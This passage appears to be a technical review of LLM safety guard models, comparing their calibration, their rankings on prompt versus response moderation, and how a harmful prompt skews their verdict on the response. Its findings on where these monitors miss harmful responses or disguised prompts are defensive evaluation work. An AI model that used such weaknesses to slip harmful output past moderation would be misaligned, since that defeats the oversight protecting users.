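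Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard both score above 80 F1 on the older HarmBench responses. Newer response models may write harmful answers that are less blatant, or Li and colleagues may define harm more strictly. Their scheme includes a "potentially harmful" level for text that hints at a method without the details needed to carry it out, and Meta's policy may not cover such text. Either way, a good score on answers from 2023 is weak evidence about answers from a current model. Even the models in this test are several generations old as of December 2026.

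Scores are probably lower on reasoning traces because traces are long and exploratory, and a risky step can sit in the middle of one that ends safely. Training on such text seems to help. Qwen3Guard's training data included reasoning, and its 8-billion-parameter model scores 84.0 in strict mode on the Qwen team's own hand-labelled set of reasoning traces and responses, compared with 71.4 for WildGuard and 59.3 for Llama Guard 4.

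### Calibration error

A guard's probabilities are useful only if they mean what they appear to mean. If it gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence, about 90 of them should be right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a guard is from this. To calculate it, sort the N verdicts into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are correct, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

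ECE = Σ (|B(m)| / N) × |acc(B(m)) − conf(B(m))|

Here B(m) is the set of verdicts in bin m, acc is the share that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins in their 2024 study.

Suppose a guard gives 80 verdicts at 95% confidence, of which 68 are right (85%), and 20 at 60% confidence, of which 13 are right (65%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5, or 9%.

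ECE depends partly on accuracy. A guard that was completely confident in every verdict would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so a more accurate guard can have a lower ECE even if its confidence scores are no better at indicating how reliable it is.

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on twelve datasets. Six judge both prompts and responses, and their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged 21% on seven prompt sets and 22% on four response sets. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, which was more than their accuracy justified.

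On the WildGuardMix test set, where both tasks use the same exchanges, Llama Guard 3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20.5% on prompts and 11.1% on responses. WildGuard's ECE also fell, from 19.7% to 15.9%, but the defensive Aegis-Guard's rose from 8.0% to 29.3%. The base rate probably explains much of this. Only 17% of the responses are harmful, so a guard that rarely flags anything is usually right, while one that flags readily is often wrong.

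The two tasks differ far more on the adversarial HarmBench exchanges:

| Guard | ECE on adversarial prompts | ECE on the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 69.3% | 30.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 46.2% | 20.8% |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive) | 40.4% | 21.5% |
| Aegis-Guard (permissive) | 54.4% | 12.1% |
| WildGuard | 34.9% | 13.1% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial prompts differ more from a guard's training data than the responses do. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, since Llama Guard's expected calibration error was 68% on the shortest group of prompts and 66% on the longest.

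The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompt classification, however, because all of these prompts are harmful. A program that flagged everything with full confidence would have an ECE of zero on the prompts, but not on the responses. The prompt column therefore mostly shows how far each guard was from confidently labeling disguised requests as harmful.

Overconfidence can't fully explain WildGuard's ECE of 34.9% on these prompts either. All of the prompts are harmful, so WildGuard can't flag a harmless one by mistake, and its F1 of 92.8 means it caught about 87% of them and missed about 13%. Overconfidence alone can't raise ECE above the error rate, so most of the 34.9% must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence.

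### Correcting the probabilities

Liu and colleagues tested ways to correct a guard's probabilities without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides both label logits by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With T = 2, logits of 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe" give "unsafe" a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.88. The more likely label stays the same, so F1 at the usual threshold doesn't change. Choosing T requires labelled examples.

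Contextual calibration doesn't require any. The operator gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and records the probabilities b(safe) and b(unsafe). They reveal which way the guard leans before it has read anything. The correction divides each later probability by the matching value and rescales the results to sum to one:

p′(unsafe) = [p(unsafe) / b(unsafe)] / [p(safe) / b(safe) + p(unsafe) / b(unsafe)]

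Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change verdicts, because it moves the threshold for an unsafe verdict from 50% to b(unsafe), the probability of "unsafe" that the model assigns to a blank prompt. Llama Guard gives a blank prompt a 75.5% chance of being safe, so its threshold drops to 24.5%.

The table shows the average ECE for both methods.

| Guard | Prompts: original | Prompts: temperature | Prompts: contextual | Responses: original | Responses: temperature | Responses: contextual |
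|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive) | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| Aegis-Guard (permissive) | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |

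Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration suits prompts and temperature scaling suits responses. The averages support this, but the gains are small, and much of the pattern comes from how contextual calibration shifts the threshold for flagging. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, so contextual calibration lowers its threshold to a 0.5% chance of harm, and it then flags almost anything. Its expected calibration error falls to 0.1% on HarmBench's harmful prompts but rises from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI Moderation set, where most prompts are harmless. Two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts, which favours any method that makes a guard flag more.

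The defensive Aegis-Guard is instead biased toward "unsafe", giving a blank exchange only a 29.4% chance of being safe. The correction raises its threshold for flagging to about 71%, which helps on responses, where it flags too many as unsafe.

Temperature scaling works much better when T is chosen on examples similar to the test data. Liu and colleagues first chose T on XSTest and used that value throughout. On WildGuardMix's test set, it barely changed Llama Guard 3's ECE on prompts from 20.5%, and raised it on responses from 11.1% to 13.0%. When they instead chose T on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data, ECE fell to 16.4% on prompts and 8.6% on responses. Labelling a hundred exchanges is little work for most operators, so choosing T this way is probably the more practical option.

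### Scoring the text instead of the label

Lek and colleagues designed a guard to have better probabilities from the start. Most guards read a text and predict its label. Theirs, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words in the text and tests how well it can restore them, first assuming that the text is unsafe and then assuming that it is safe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

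s = log p(text | context, unsafe) − log p(text | context, safe)

A positive score s means that the unsafe label explains the text better, and 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) converts the score to a probability. When the guard judges a response, it hides words only in the response and keeps the prompt visible as context.

LLaDA-Guard has an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0875 over seven datasets, compared with 0.1384 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The comparison is less one-sided when the datasets are split by task. The seventh dataset, which is included only in the last column, contains harmless prompts that look harmful.

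| Guard | Mean ECE, three prompt sets | Mean ECE, three response sets | Mean ECE, all seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.4% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.5% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard | 10.6% | 6.9% | 10.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.3% | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 13.5% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 15.6% | 8.9% | 13.8% |

LLaDA-Guard does well on both prompts and responses but is not the best at either. WildGuard and Granite Guardian match it on responses, and Llama Guard 3 does slightly better on prompts. Qwen3Guard falls behind mostly on prompts, probably in part because it was run in strict mode. Lek and colleagues describe strict mode as Qwen3Guard's best-performing variant, but in the Qwen team's own results, loose mode scores more than 12 points higher on two of the three prompt sets.

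These figures aren't comparable with those from the 2024 study. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 7.1% for Llama Guard 3 on the OpenAI Moderation set, while Liu and colleagues report 13.9%. Some F1 scores differ even more. WildGuard scores 92.4 on Lek and colleagues' sample of SafeRLHF but about 64 in three other papers, so their sample must differ in some important way.

Lek and colleagues also tested LLaDA-Guard with the same weights but had it predict the label directly, as an ordinary guard does. Scoring the text instead raised F1 by about 8 to 9 points on BeaverTails and XSTest-Response, but by less than 2 points on each of the three prompt sets. The direct version may be an unfairly weak baseline, because they had trained the model to score text. Still, a method that has to account for the response's words seems to help most when the guard is judging the response.

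## How the ranking of guard models changes

A team choosing a guard model mostly needs to know whether the best guard for prompts is also the best for responses. That depends on how the guards rank on each task, not on their absolute scores. Several comparisons include enough models to check whether the ranking changes.

### GuardBench

GuardBench (2024) was the first large comparison of guard models. Bassani and Sanchez tested 13 models on 40 datasets and concluded that guards score similarly on prompts but differ more on conversations, where MD-Judge did best. They also found that small classifiers built for social media often scored closer to the guards on conversations than on prompts.

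The table gives F1 on their pool of English prompts and on the two conversation sets that consist of single questions and answers.

| Model | Pooled prompts | BeaverTails | UnsafeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 0.861 | 0.887 | 0.842 |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive) | 0.850 | 0.778 | 0.792 |
| Aegis-Guard (permissive) | 0.841 | 0.755 | 0.793 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.828 | 0.755 | 0.787 |
| Llama Guard | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.668 |
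| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.804 | 0.696 | 0.758 |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 0.651 | 0.643 | 0.674 |
| Detoxify (original) | 0.427 | 0.173 | 0.046 |

The gaps between guard models are wider on responses than on prompts. F1 for the first five models, all guards, varies by less than 5 points on the pooled prompts but by 20 on BeaverTails and 17 on UnsafeQA. The order hardly changes, though. MD-Judge is first in every column, and the original Llama Guard is the weakest of the five.

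Guards score close together on prompts when their results are pooled over many sets, but they can differ widely on a single set. On MITRE, a set of 977 cyberattack prompts that isn't in the pool, the original Llama Guard caught 13% and Llama Guard 2 caught 87%.

MD-Judge had an advantage on BeaverTails because its developers trained it on that dataset. It leads on six of the eight conversation sets, or five of the seven without BeaverTails (not counting the general-purpose Mistral model that used its policy). UnsafeQA is the cleaner test, and MD-Judge still leads by about 5 points there, so it was probably the best of these guards at judging responses. Its lead on prompts is less convincing. The developers also trained it on ToxicChat, which makes up a sixth of the prompt pool. It scores 0.816 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.577 for the defensive Aegis-Guard, which may be enough to explain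 its 1-point lead on the pool.

The finding about small classifiers is less well supported. ConvAbuse, one of the "conversation" sets that test guards on the user's last message, contains abuse directed at chatbots. The three Detoxify models score between 0.67 and 0.68 on it, close to MD-Judge's 0.70, while the original Llama Guard scores zero. On BeaverTails and UnsafeQA, where the last message is the model's answer, the Detoxify models score between 0.05 and 0.24. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that the extra context in conversations helps small classifiers. A simpler explanation is that insults aimed at chatbots resemble the forum insults these classifiers learned to detect.

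ToxiGen HateBERT seems to be an exception, because it slightly outscores Llama Guard on UnsafeQA. But neither model does noticeably better than flagging everything, which gives an F1 of 0.667 on a balanced set like this one.

A public GuardBench leaderboard followed in 2025. IBM's Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places at its launch, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. The leaderboard lists prompt and response results in separate columns. The response column covers about 33,000 single-turn exchanges, which matches the combined size of BeaverTails and UnsafeQA, so datasets that judge a user's last message no longer affect the response results.

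The 15 guards rank in nearly the same order on English prompts as on responses, and thirteen of them move by at most one place. Granite Guardian 3.0 8B falls from 1st on prompts to 6th on responses, and MD-Judge rises from 6th to 2nd. MD-Judge is only 11th overall because the overall ranking averages six columns, five of which are for prompts in different languages, and it does poorly on the four translated sets. A team choosing a guard for English responses by overall rank could easily have overlooked it.

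### Ranking guards on the same exchanges

GuardBench uses different texts for each task, so a guard's rank can change because of the texts. The general subset of SEA-SafeguardBench, from December 2025, avoids this problem by labeling both the prompt and the response in each exchange. Tasawong and colleagues drew 200 exchanges each from WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0 and JailbreakBench, a set of harmful and harmless requests. Bilingual speakers then corrected machine translations of the exchanges into seven Southeast Asian languages.

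Twenty models have scores on both tasks, including general-purpose models that the researchers instructed to moderate, such as GPT-4o. The table shows ten of the 20, with each model's AUPRC on the English version and its rank among all 20.

| Model | Prompts: AUPRC | Prompts: rank | Responses: AUPRC | Responses: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 1 | 90.4 | 3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 2 | 91.3 | 2 |
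| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 3 | 92.1 | 1 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral 8B | 93.0 | 4 | 87.5 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 | 5 | 88.1 | 5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 92.2 | 6 | 80.1 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0 | 7 | 88.3 | 4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B | 91.3 | 8 | 77.8 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5 | 13 | 85.5 | 8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0 | 16 | 78.2 | 16 |

The same three models take the top three places on both tasks. The two PolyGuard models built on Qwen fall the most on responses. The larger one is less than 2 points behind Llama Guard 3 on prompts but 12 points behind on responses, a gap too large to be noise in a set of 600. Smaller changes in rank mean less, because only 2.4 points separate 6th place from 12th on prompts and a different sample of exchanges could easily reorder those models.

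Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree. For each of n models, take the difference d between its two ranks. Then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Squaring the differences makes one large move count for more than several small ones. Models with equal scores each get the average of their places, so the two tied for 18th on responses both get 18.5.

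For the 20 models, the squared differences add up to 242.5:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 242.5) / (20 × 399) ≈ 0.82

The two rankings therefore agree quite well, and most of the disagreement comes from the PolyGuard-Qwen family, which accounts for 145 of the 242.5. Leaving out that family and re-ranking the other 18 models raises ρ to 0.94.

It isn't clear why these two models fall so far. PolyGuard-Ministral, from the same family but with a different base model, drops only two places. Using Qwen as the base model doesn't obviously explain the fall either, since Qwen3Guard ranks 2nd on both tasks.

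On the translated versions of the same exchanges, ρ is 0.94 across all 20 models. A guard that handles a language poorly will do badly on both prompts and responses, and this may matter more than any particular strength at classifying one or the other. PolyGuard-Qwen 8B has already dropped to 11th on the translated prompts, so it can lose fewer places on the responses.

The two rankings agree less on the subset about local norms. On the English version, ρ is 0.67 across 19 models, excluding Google Model Armor because its AUPRC there is an artefact. Qwen3Guard moves from 10th on prompts to 1st on responses. PolyGuard-Qwen 8B, which fell far on the general subset, rises from 11th to 4th. Part of these changes must come from how the benchmark converts its "sensitive" labels. For example, it counts flagging criticism of a royal family as an error in a prompt but as correct in a response.

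The paper's overall averages are a worse basis for comparing the tasks because they cover different subsets. The prompt average covers three, but the response average covers only two, since the prompts written by native speakers have no responses. Those prompts are also the easiest for most models. Llama Guard 3 8B seems to be better at prompts, averaging 80.2 on them and 77.7 on responses, but without the extra subset its prompt average drops to 72.1, below its response average.

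The averages also change the ranks. PolyGuard-Qwen 8B rises slightly, from 13th on prompts to 10th on responses, whereas it falls steeply on the general English exchanges. Qwen3Guard appears to jump from 8th to 1st, but it ranks 2nd on both tasks when they use the same exchanges and unconverted sensitive labels.

### How much of the change comes from the test set

Two comparisons from 2026 give lower correlations. Zaratiana and colleagues compare seven guards, including their own GLiGuard (0.3 billion parameters), on five prompt sets and four response sets.

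| Guard | Prompts: average F1 | Prompts: rank | Responses: average F1 | Responses: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 89.4 | 1 | 69.3 | 6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.7 | 2 | 84.1 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 88.0 | 3 | 82.4 | 3 |
| GLiGuard | 87.7 | 4 | 82.7 | 2 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 84.6 | 5 | 75.9 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 82.5 | 6 | 70.8 | 5 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 69.6 | 7 | 66.5 | 7 |

Here ρ is only 0.43, but again this is because of one model, PolyGuard-Qwen. Without it, ρ is 0.94 for the remaining six. PolyGuard-Qwen's weakness on responses has now appeared in two separate comparisons, so it is probably real, although it doesn't appear in every comparison. In the Qwen team's comparison, PolyGuard's F1 on the WildGuardMix responses was 77.9, higher than WildGuard's.

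GLiGuard's 2nd place on responses is less secure than it looks because it depends on one dataset, SafeRLHF, where GLiGuard scores 84.5 and the next best guard scores 70.5. On the other three response sets, GLiGuard averages 82.1, compared with 88.6 for Qwen3Guard and 88.5 for WildGuard. GLiGuard may also have been tested on an easier sample of SafeRLHF than the other guards were. On the sample that Lek and colleagues used, ten of 13 guards scored above 84.5, including Llama Guard 4, which scores only 42.5 in GLiGuard's comparison. Even so, GLiGuard is competitive with guards more than 20 times its size.

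Lek and colleagues tested their 13 guards on three prompt sets and three response sets. The prompt and response rankings correlate at ρ = 0.68 using F1 averaged by task, and at 0.86 using AUPRC averaged the same way. Since AUPRC doesn't depend on a threshold, some of the reordering in F1 probably comes from where each guard's threshold is set. ShieldGemma 9B, however, falls from 5th on prompts to 11th on responses by F1 and from 6th to 11th by AUPRC, so moving its threshold wouldn't prevent the drop.

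LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, has the best overall F1, at 84.91 to WildGuard's 84.83. It ranks 1st on prompts and 3rd on responses, and WildGuard does the reverse. Because the gap is only 0.08 points, the overall winner depends on how many prompt sets and response sets the average includes.

A correlation of 0.68 is hard to interpret without knowing how well rankings agree when the task stays the same. The scores for individual test sets provide this baseline.

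| Test sets | What differs | ρ on F1 | ρ on AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest and XSTest-Response | Task | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| ToxicChat and XSTest | Prompts | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation | Prompts | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| OpenAI Moderation and XSTest | Prompts | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| SafeRLHF and BeaverTails | Exchanges | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The ranking of these guard models depends more on the test set than on whether they moderate prompts or responses. The rankings on XSTest's prompts and on the responses to them are nearly identical, while the rankings on two prompt sets can differ a lot. For example, Llama Guard 3 is 1st by F1 on the OpenAI Moderation set and 9th on ToxicChat. Most comparisons use different datasets for prompts and responses, so much of the change in ranking may come from the datasets rather than the task.

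The XSTest result may not hold on other test sets. WildGuardMix also has labels for both the prompt and the response in each exchange, and on its test set, the prompt and response rankings of the seven guards in the *RealGuard* comparison correlate at ρ = 0.64. Most of the difference between the two rankings comes from Roblox Guard 1.0, which rises from 6th on prompts to 2nd on responses. But six of the seven guards are within 5 points of each other on prompts, so their order there is partly due to chance.

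A difference in base rates can also change the ranking of guards even when their skill stays the same. For example, the four hypothetical guards tied on the WildGuardMix prompts but not on the responses.

### Guards with and without reasoning

The rankings can also differ by type of guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tests whether a guard needs to write out its reasoning before it judges a response. Na's ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, gives a probability of harm directly. Na compares it mainly with GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner that also accepts images and reasons before each verdict. GuardReasoner-VL has an "Eco" variant that uses fewer words. All three models were trained on the same 123,093 examples, but Na removed the reasoning for ResponseGuard.

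The averages are F1 scores weighted by the size of each test set.

| Guard | Responses: text only | Responses: all | Prompts: text only | Prompts: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResponseGuard 2B | 79.71 | 77.31 | 77.76 | 75.91 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 78.83 | 76.56 | 78.74 | 78.71 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B Eco | 79.31 | 77.14 | 78.43 | 77.39 |

ResponseGuard is slightly ahead on responses, but both reasoning guards beat it on prompts. This holds for text alone and for the full set. Most of the overall gap on prompts comes from two sets with images. On one, a collection of harmful images, ResponseGuard scores 65.5 and the 3B reasoning guard 70.9. Na suspects that both designs struggle to interpret images because neither adapts its vision component to the task, but didn't test this.

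ResponseGuard's lead on responses is small and depends on how the text sets are weighted. ResponseGuard is ahead on SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, which contain about two thirds of the text responses, while the 3B reasoning guard is ahead on the other three text sets. If all five sets counted equally, both guards would average 81.32, and the Eco variant would beat them with 81.62. The guards are therefore about equally good at judging responses, but ResponseGuard takes 68 milliseconds per verdict and the 3B reasoning guard takes about 10 seconds.

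Na argues that reasoning matters more for prompts, since the user's intent can be ambiguous, while the harm in a response is usually obvious. The scores fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the guards have different base models and the gap on text prompts is only 1 point. In a more direct test, the 3B guard generated its reasoning several times for the same input. This changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text, so the particular reasoning it wrote rarely decided the outcome. The test doesn't show how the same guard would do without reasoning.

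F1 also doesn't show how much an operator can adjust a guard's threshold, which could matter more than any of these gaps. The 3B reasoning guard gives 99.8% of its inputs a probability of almost exactly zero or one, which leaves little room for adjustment. When false alarms are limited to 1% of harmless items, it keeps only about a tenth of its recall. ResponseGuard's probabilities are more spread out, with a calibration error of 4.3%. This difference could easily decide which guard to use in a product with a strict limit on false alarms.

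### What a ranking on prompts tells a buyer

Some rankings score only prompts. Artificial Analysis published one such comparison around June 2026, using 7,232 prompts: 1,699 from WildGuardMix's test set, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. The article describes the three datasets as together covering prompt harm, response harm and refusals, but its methodology section says the test scored no responses. The headline figure is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores.

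This ranking is useful to someone buying an input guard because it reports recall and specificity separately. Developers of a children's product can look for a guard that misses little, and developers of a writing tool can look for one that rarely interferes. The ranking also includes latency, which Artificial Analysis measured on the same hardware for all but one of the models. Each dataset counts equally, so ToxicChat determines a third of the headline score. Because ToxicChat has a low base rate, guards that raise many false alarms lose a lot of points.

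A guard's rank on prompts is only indirect evidence of how well it moderates responses. Comparisons that cover both tasks show how much performance a buyer might lose by using the top-ranked prompt guard on responses.

| Comparison | Models | ρ | Best on prompts | Its response score | Best response score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardBench leaderboard (F1) | 15 | 0.92 | Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 84.3 | 86.2 |
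| Tasawong and colleagues, general English (AUPRC) | 20 | 0.82 | GPT-4o | 90.4 | 92.1 |
| Na (F1) | 7 | 0.75 | GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 76.6 | 77.3 |
| Lek and colleagues (F1) | 13 | 0.68 | LLaDA-Guard | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| Zaratiana and colleagues (F1) | 7 | 0.43 | PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 69.3 | 84.1 |

In four of the five comparisons, the buyer would lose 2 points or less. In the fifth, the buyer would lose almost 15 points and could not have predicted this from PolyGuard-Qwen's prompt scores. A ranking on prompts is therefore a decent way to make a shortlist, but choosing a model from it without testing responses carries a small risk of a very bad result.

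The ranking by speed may also change, because answers are usually longer than prompts. Zaratiana and colleagues measured latency at several input lengths. With 64 tokens, ShieldGemma 27B took 85 milliseconds and Qwen3Guard 8B took 426, a fivefold difference. With 1,024 tokens, ShieldGemma took 314 milliseconds and Qwen3Guard took 486. ShieldGemma generates only a one-word verdict, so it spends most of its time processing the input, and a long answer slows it down much more than it slows Qwen3Guard.

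When a benchmark combines prompt and output moderation in one score, a buyer can't tell which task a guard is good at. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* pools 79,331 samples from four datasets and ranks 14 guards by recall, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard first at 84%. One of the datasets, StrongREJECT, consists of requests, while another, BeaverTails, consists of questions with answers.

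Testing a shortlist of guards on responses takes little extra work, because the WildGuardMix test set that Artificial Analysis used already includes labelled responses. A buyer can start with those. Because test sets differ, it is also worth labelling a few hundred answers from the product's own model and testing the guards on them.

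## How the prompt sways the verdict on the response

A guard model that reads a whole exchange should use the prompt only to understand the response. Prompt influence is the effect of the prompt's harmfulness on the verdict about the response, when the response itself doesn't justify that effect. A guard that is strongly influenced in this way is partly judging the prompt a second time.

Benchmark scores don't easily show the prompt's effect on the verdict, because in most test sets harmful responses follow harmful prompts. Researchers have instead changed only the prompt or only the response to see whether the verdict changes.

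### Blanking the response

Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from the WildGuardMix test set, replaced each response with a single space, and had three versions of Llama Guard classify the response. A space is harmless, so the correct verdict is always "safe". The table gives the average probability the models assigned to "safe". The last column comes from a separate test in which the prompt was also a space.

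| Guard | Safe prompt, blank response | Unsafe prompt, blank response | Both blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1% | 29.0% | 73.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% | 99.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% | 98.8% |

The prompt affects the verdict, and the gap between safe and unsafe prompts grows with each version, from 33 points to 47. Liu and colleagues conclude that these guards behave as if they were classifying prompts even when asked to classify responses.

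Llama Guard 3 leans more toward "unsafe" for both harmful and unharmful prompts when it judges a blank response than when it classifies the prompts directly, and it separates the two kinds less well. When it classifies prompts from this test set, it wrongly flags about 4% of the unharmful ones and catches about 65% of the harmful ones. With a blank response, it gives "unsafe" an average probability of 37% after safe prompts and 84% after unsafe ones. An average probability isn't the same as a share of verdicts, but the differences are large.

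A likelier explanation is that the guard's training data contains nothing like a real question with no response, so the guard bases its verdict on what usually follows such a prompt. If that's right, the test shows that Llama Guard 3 has learned to associate harmful prompts with harmful responses, but not how much this association affects its verdict when there is a real response.

### Hiding the prompt

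Tasawong and colleagues did the reverse. They had Llama Guard 3 8B judge each response in SEA-SafeguardBench twice, once with the prompt visible and once without it. In both runs, the guard also judged the prompt separately. The results are confusion matrices, which compare each exchange's true labels with the guard's labels.

| Exchange | Guard's verdicts | Prompt shown | Prompt hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
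| Harmful prompt, unharmful response | Both harmful (false alarm on the response) | 4% | 1% |
| Harmful prompt, harmful response | Only the prompt harmful (missed response) | 16% | 26% |

These rows leave out exchanges in which the guard passed the prompt. With the prompt shown, it passed both the prompt and the response in another 25% of the fully harmful exchanges, so in total it missed the response in 41% of fully harmful exchanges.

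Tasawong and colleagues interpret the changes as evidence that the guard relies on a shortcut, in which a harmful prompt makes it more likely to flag the response, whatever the response contains. The fall from 4% to 1% supports this, because those responses were harmless and the guard stopped flagging some of them when the prompt was removed from its input.

The rise from 16% to 26% shows the opposite effect, because those responses were harmful and seeing the prompt helped the guard catch them. The benchmark's label counts suggest about 1,240 exchanges of the first kind and 2,320 of the second. If the test covered all of them, hiding the prompt did more harm than good, preventing roughly 40 false alarms but causing roughly 230 extra misses.

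Hiding the prompt from the moderator could be worthwhile in a product whose response model rarely complies with harmful prompts. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful prompts and the model answers 990 of them harmlessly. At the same rates, hiding the prompt would prevent about 30 false alarms and cause one extra miss.

Raising the guard's decision threshold would also have reduced false alarms and increased misses, so these figures can't show whether the prompt helped the guard understand the responses or just made it more likely to flag them.

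In the same test, Llama Guard 3 misclassified over 99% of the exchanges in which a harmful response followed a safe prompt, often by labeling both the prompt and the response safe. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the model underestimates the risk of harmful responses to prompts that seem benign.

A more mundane explanation is the benchmark's conversion of "sensitive" labels, which counts sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. After the conversion, 866 exchanges pair a safe prompt with a harmful response, but annotators had labelled both halves "sensitive" in 830 of them. To classify any of these 830 correctly, a guard has to give opposite verdicts on two texts that annotators put in the same class. Only 18 exchanges pair a clearly safe prompt with a clearly harmful response, and 16 of those appear to be two exchanges repeated in eight languages. The 99% figure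 is therefore largely a result of the conversion and very weak evidence of prompt influence.

### The same response after two prompts

Lek and colleagues ran a more direct test when they introduced LLaDA-Guard. They paired each of 250 safe responses once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. A guard that judges the response should give nearly the same verdicts both times. They call any increase in "unsafe" verdicts with the unsafe prompts prompt leakage.

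| Guard | Rise in average probability of "unsafe" (points) | Rise in share of responses flagged (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 29.2 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.6 | 20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 12.2 | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.8 | 0.0 |

This is the best evidence that the prompt affects the verdict, often substantially. The responses are real text, the prompt is included as it would be in a product, and only the prompt changes. Swapping the prompt makes Qwen3Guard flag 106 more of the 250 safe responses.

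Some of those flags may be justified, since a short answer such as "Yes" can become dangerous when the question changes. Strict mode also counts a move from "Safe" to "Controversial" as a new flag, which probably inflates Qwen3Guard's figure.

The test includes no harmful responses, so it measures only how using the prompt hurts a guard's verdicts, not how it helps. A guard that never flagged anything would get a perfect result. ShieldGemma's zero therefore means little by itself, given that two of its three versions have F1 scores below 0.3 on both SafeRLHF and BeaverTails in the same paper. NemoGuard's result is more meaningful because it does well on those sets. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, which have the most prompt influence, are among the best guards on the paper's response sets, so a guard can do very well on a benchmark while relying heavily on the prompt.

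### Why training produces this

Guard models learn from labelled exchanges. In the usual set-up, training adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the correct label Y for the response:

loss = −log p(Y | X, R)

The loss depends only on the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, so training reinforces any cue that predicts that label, whether the cue is in the prompt or the response.

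The prompt can be a very good cue to whether the response is harmful. In the general subset of SEA-SafeguardBench, 249 of the 349 harmful prompts (71%) have a harmful response, but only 2 of the 251 safe prompts (0.8%) do, according to Tasawong and colleagues' label counts.

If a training set had the same proportions, a model that based its predictions only on the overall share of harmful responses would have an average loss of 0.68. Adding whether each prompt was harmful could cut the loss by almost half, to 0.37, without using the text of any response. A harmful prompt is also often easier to spot than harm in a long answer.

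The same proportions make the shortcut hard to detect with a benchmark. A program that copied the true prompt label onto each response would have an F1 of 0.83 on these exchanges:

F1 = 2 × 249 / (349 + 251) = 0.83

Llama Guard 3's F1 on the English responses is 0.795, which is lower than a perfect prompt classifier would score by labeling each response from its prompt alone.

Pairing each prompt with a refusal and a compliant answer, as in most of WildGuard's training exchanges, only partly removes the correlation between harmful prompts and harmful responses. About half the responses to harmful prompts are then labeled harmful, but both answers to an innocent prompt are usually harmless, so a harmful prompt still makes a harmful response far more likely. Removing the correlation would also require many harmful responses to innocent prompts, which are hard to collect.

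WildGuard's output format might strengthen the effect, because the model writes its verdict on the prompt just before its verdict on the response. But this can't be the main cause in general, because Qwen3Guard gives no verdict on the prompt when it judges a response, and the prompt influences its verdict even more.

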